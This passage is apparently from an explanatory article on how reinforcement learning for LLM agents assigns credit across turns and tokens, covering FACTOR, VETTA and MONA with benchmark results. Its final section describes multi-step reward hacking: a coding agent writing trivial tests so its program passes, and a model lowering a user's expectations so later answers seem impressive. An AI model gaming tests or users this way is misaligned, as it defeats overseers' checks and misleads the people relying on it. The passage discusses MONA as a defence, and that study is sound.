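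Suppose a run succeeds with a score of 1, the baseline is 0.5, and the critic predicts 0.4 after the first action and 0.9 after the second. The three actions get credits of −0.1, +0.5 and +0.1, which add up to +0.5. Ma and colleagues compared these credits with separate estimates from more continuations. The signs agreed 84 percent of the time overall, and agreement rose from 77 percent early in the part of training they examined to 89 percent late in it.

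FACTOR builds on SERL, a method that gives every action the same credit but adjusts the weights of individual tokens. The next table compares success rates for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulator of science experiments.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4 | 64.3 | 35.5 |
| SERL | 89.8 | 80.0 | 44.7 |
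| FACTOR with equal credit for every action | 89.9 | 80.5 | 45.4 |
| FACTOR with the action credits shuffled | 90.8 | 82.5 | 44.9 |
| FACTOR | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |

Most of the improvement over GRPO was already present in SERL. FACTOR's separate credit for each action added 1.9 to 3.5 points. Shuffling the credits removed this gain on ScienceWorld, where it was largest, which is good evidence that the right actions were getting the credit. On WebShop, shuffling made no difference, so FACTOR's gain there must have had another cause, perhaps the change in the size of the updates.

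FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL and 25 percent more time. With the same computing time, SERL still scored 1.6 to 3.6 points lower. Ma and colleagues name the need for restorable states as the main limitation. PROVER has the same limitation, and both papers used simulators that can return to an earlier state.

### Dividing a turn's credit among its tokens

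An agent's turn usually contains a long passage of reasoning and then a short command, and only the command affects the environment. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the command made up 3.9 percent of a 3-billion-parameter model's tokens in Sokoban and 7.3 percent in WebShop. If every token gets equal credit, nearly all the weight in training falls on the reasoning.

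He and colleagues argue that the commands carry most of the useful signal. In Sokoban, they compared how uncertain a fixed copy of the model was about each token with how much the results varied between runs of the same puzzle. Uncertainty about the command had a correlation of 0.54 with this variation, while uncertainty about the reasoning had almost none.

This does not show that the commands deserve most of the credit. If the reasoning ends with "so I should push the box left", the decision has already been made, so the word "left" in the command is nearly certain and its advantage is close to zero. Even so, giving reasoning tokens less weight and uncertain command tokens more worked well. With PPO, the final success rate of the 3-billion-parameter model in Sokoban rose from 26.2 to 37.5 percent. The average gain over four environments was 17.0 points with PPO and 34.6 with GRPO. Part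 of the gain with GRPO came from greater stability, because GRPO with equal weights lost much of its peak performance by the end of training.

FACTOR uses the environment's reply to divide a command's credit among its tokens. A copy of the model scores the command with that reply in its input. Suppose the agent writes "take apple from shelf" and the simulator replies "Nothing happens", because the apple is on the table. The copy then gives "shelf" a much lower probability than the agent did. If the action's credit is −0.4, FACTOR might give "shelf" −1.0 and the other three words −0.2 each. The average stays at −0.4, and no token can get credit of the opposite sign. FACTOR also averages over the tokens in each command before averaging over commands, so a long command has no more influence than a short one with the same credit. The reasoning tokens all get the advantage of the whole run.

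Ma and colleagues tested these token weights by replacing tokens in actions with positive credit. Replacing the tokens with the largest weights reduced the return by 13.7 percentage points more than replacing those with the smallest, so the weights did identify words that mattered to the result. The benefit of using the weights in training was less clear. When they gave all tokens in a command equal credit instead, success fell by 1.6 points on WebShop and 2.1 on ScienceWorld but rose by 0.2 on ALFWorld, where they had done the replacement test.

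### VETTA

Chen and colleagues estimate both levels of credit with a critic and need no restored states. Their method, VETTA, uses one network with two outputs. One predicts the value before each turn, and the other predicts it before each token. Generalized advantage estimation turns these predictions into an advantage for every turn and every token, and the credit for token j of turn k is

$$A_{k,j}=A^{\text{turn}}_k+\alpha\big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j}-\bar A^{\text{tok}}_k\big)$$

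where the bar marks the average over the tokens of that turn. The term in brackets averages zero within each turn, so the turn's own advantage sets the average credit, and α controls how much the tokens differ from one another.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a successful run in ALFWorld. The task is to look at a book under a desk lamp, and success earns a reward of 10. The agent goes to a desk, picks up a book and switches on the lamp.

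| Turn | Credit for the turn | Adjustments for some of its words |
|---|---|---|
| Go to desk 1 | +1.494 | |
| Take book 4 from desk 1 | +2.348 | "take" +0.180, "from" −0.695 |
| Use desklamp 1 | +1.875 | "desklamp" +0.421, "1" +0.441 |

The word "desklamp" ends up with credit of 1.875 + 0.421, or about 2.30, and "from" with about 1.65. It is tempting to conclude that "desklamp" was a good choice and "from" a less useful one, but the numbers don't mean that. With the settings Chen and colleagues used, the adjustment for a token, before multiplying by α, is

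$$\bar V_k - V_{k,j}$$

where V_{k,j} is the value predicted just before the token and V̄_k is the average of these predictions over the turn. So "from" loses credit because the prediction was already high once the agent had written "take book 4". Another word in its place would have had nearly the same adjustment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not identify the effect of replacing a token. The adjustment works largely like a baseline, which can reduce noise without judging the word itself.

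VETTA had the highest overall success rate in all of the paper's comparisons. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 91.9 percent on ALFWorld and 73.8 percent on WebShop, compared with 86.1 and 67.4 percent for GiGPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it led the next best method by only about one percentage point on each. In Sokoban with a reward only for success, VETTA solved 84.9 percent of the puzzles. The success rate was 78.1 percent when the critic estimated values only for turns, and 35.4 percent when it estimated them only for tokens. Most of the benefit in Sokoban therefore came from assigning credit to whole turns.

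The results depend heavily on α. Raising it from 1 to 3 increased success on WebShop from 59.7 to 73.8 percent but reduced success on ALFWorld from 91.9 to 79.8 percent. Chen and colleagues used different values of α for different tasks, and with the wrong value VETTA would have done worse than GiGPO. The reported variation comes from running one trained model several times, not from repeating the training.

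In practice, the critic can be small. A critic with only the first two of the model's 28 layers led to higher success rates than a full-sized one on ALFWorld and WebShop, and took about 90 percent less time to run and train. This removes much of the computational burden that led researchers to drop the critic from GRPO.

### Whether credit should always reach back

All these methods try to trace a final reward back to the turns that caused it. If the reward is flawed, tracing it accurately also teaches the model to prepare to exploit the flaw many turns in advance.

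Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward is the share of tests that the program passes. It would get 0.6 with careful tests and 1 with trivial ones. Accurate credit assignment gives positive credit to writing trivial tests, because that step led to a higher reward. This is an example of *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action receives no reward itself but makes a later, undeserved reward possible.

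*MONA* (2025) proposes to prevent it by stopping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For each step separately, training maximises the average of

$$r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the coding example, suppose the overseer reads the tests and gives the careful ones 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.2. The test-writing step then earns more for careful tests, and the agent gains nothing at that step from making the later one easier.

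As with TAMER, the agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. *MONA* argues that this is safer, because a long strategy that the overseer doesn't understand earns no extra approval, so the agent has no reason to learn it.

The protection depends on the approval reflecting the overseer's own judgment of the work instead of a prediction of the flawed reward. If the approval exactly matched the change in expected future reward, the sum above would differ from the ordinary advantage only by the randomness of what follows the action, and the agent would still learn to write trivial tests. Even with independent approval, the agent can learn to hack the reward within a single step by writing tests that merely look careful. *MONA* accepts this trade-off because a problem confined to one step is easier to address.

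The drawback is that the agent cannot learn a useful strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. In the key and door example, an overseer who does not know about the door has no reason to approve of picking up the key. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually learn the key's value from the reward at the door, but an agent trained with *MONA* would not, because *MONA* does not credit the earlier choice with that reward.

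Standard chat RLHF has a similar restriction. A question that leads to a better answer later gets credit only if the rater already values the question itself. For the same reason, this training doesn't reward a model for lowering a user's expectations early on so that a later answer seems impressive. Training on whole conversations can teach both behaviors. Credit that crosses turns is therefore safest when the final reward is hard to exploit, as when a program checks whether a household task is complete. When the reward is a learned score or a user's rating, rewarding each step according to an overseer's approval is a reasonable alternative if the overseer understands the task well enough to judge the steps.
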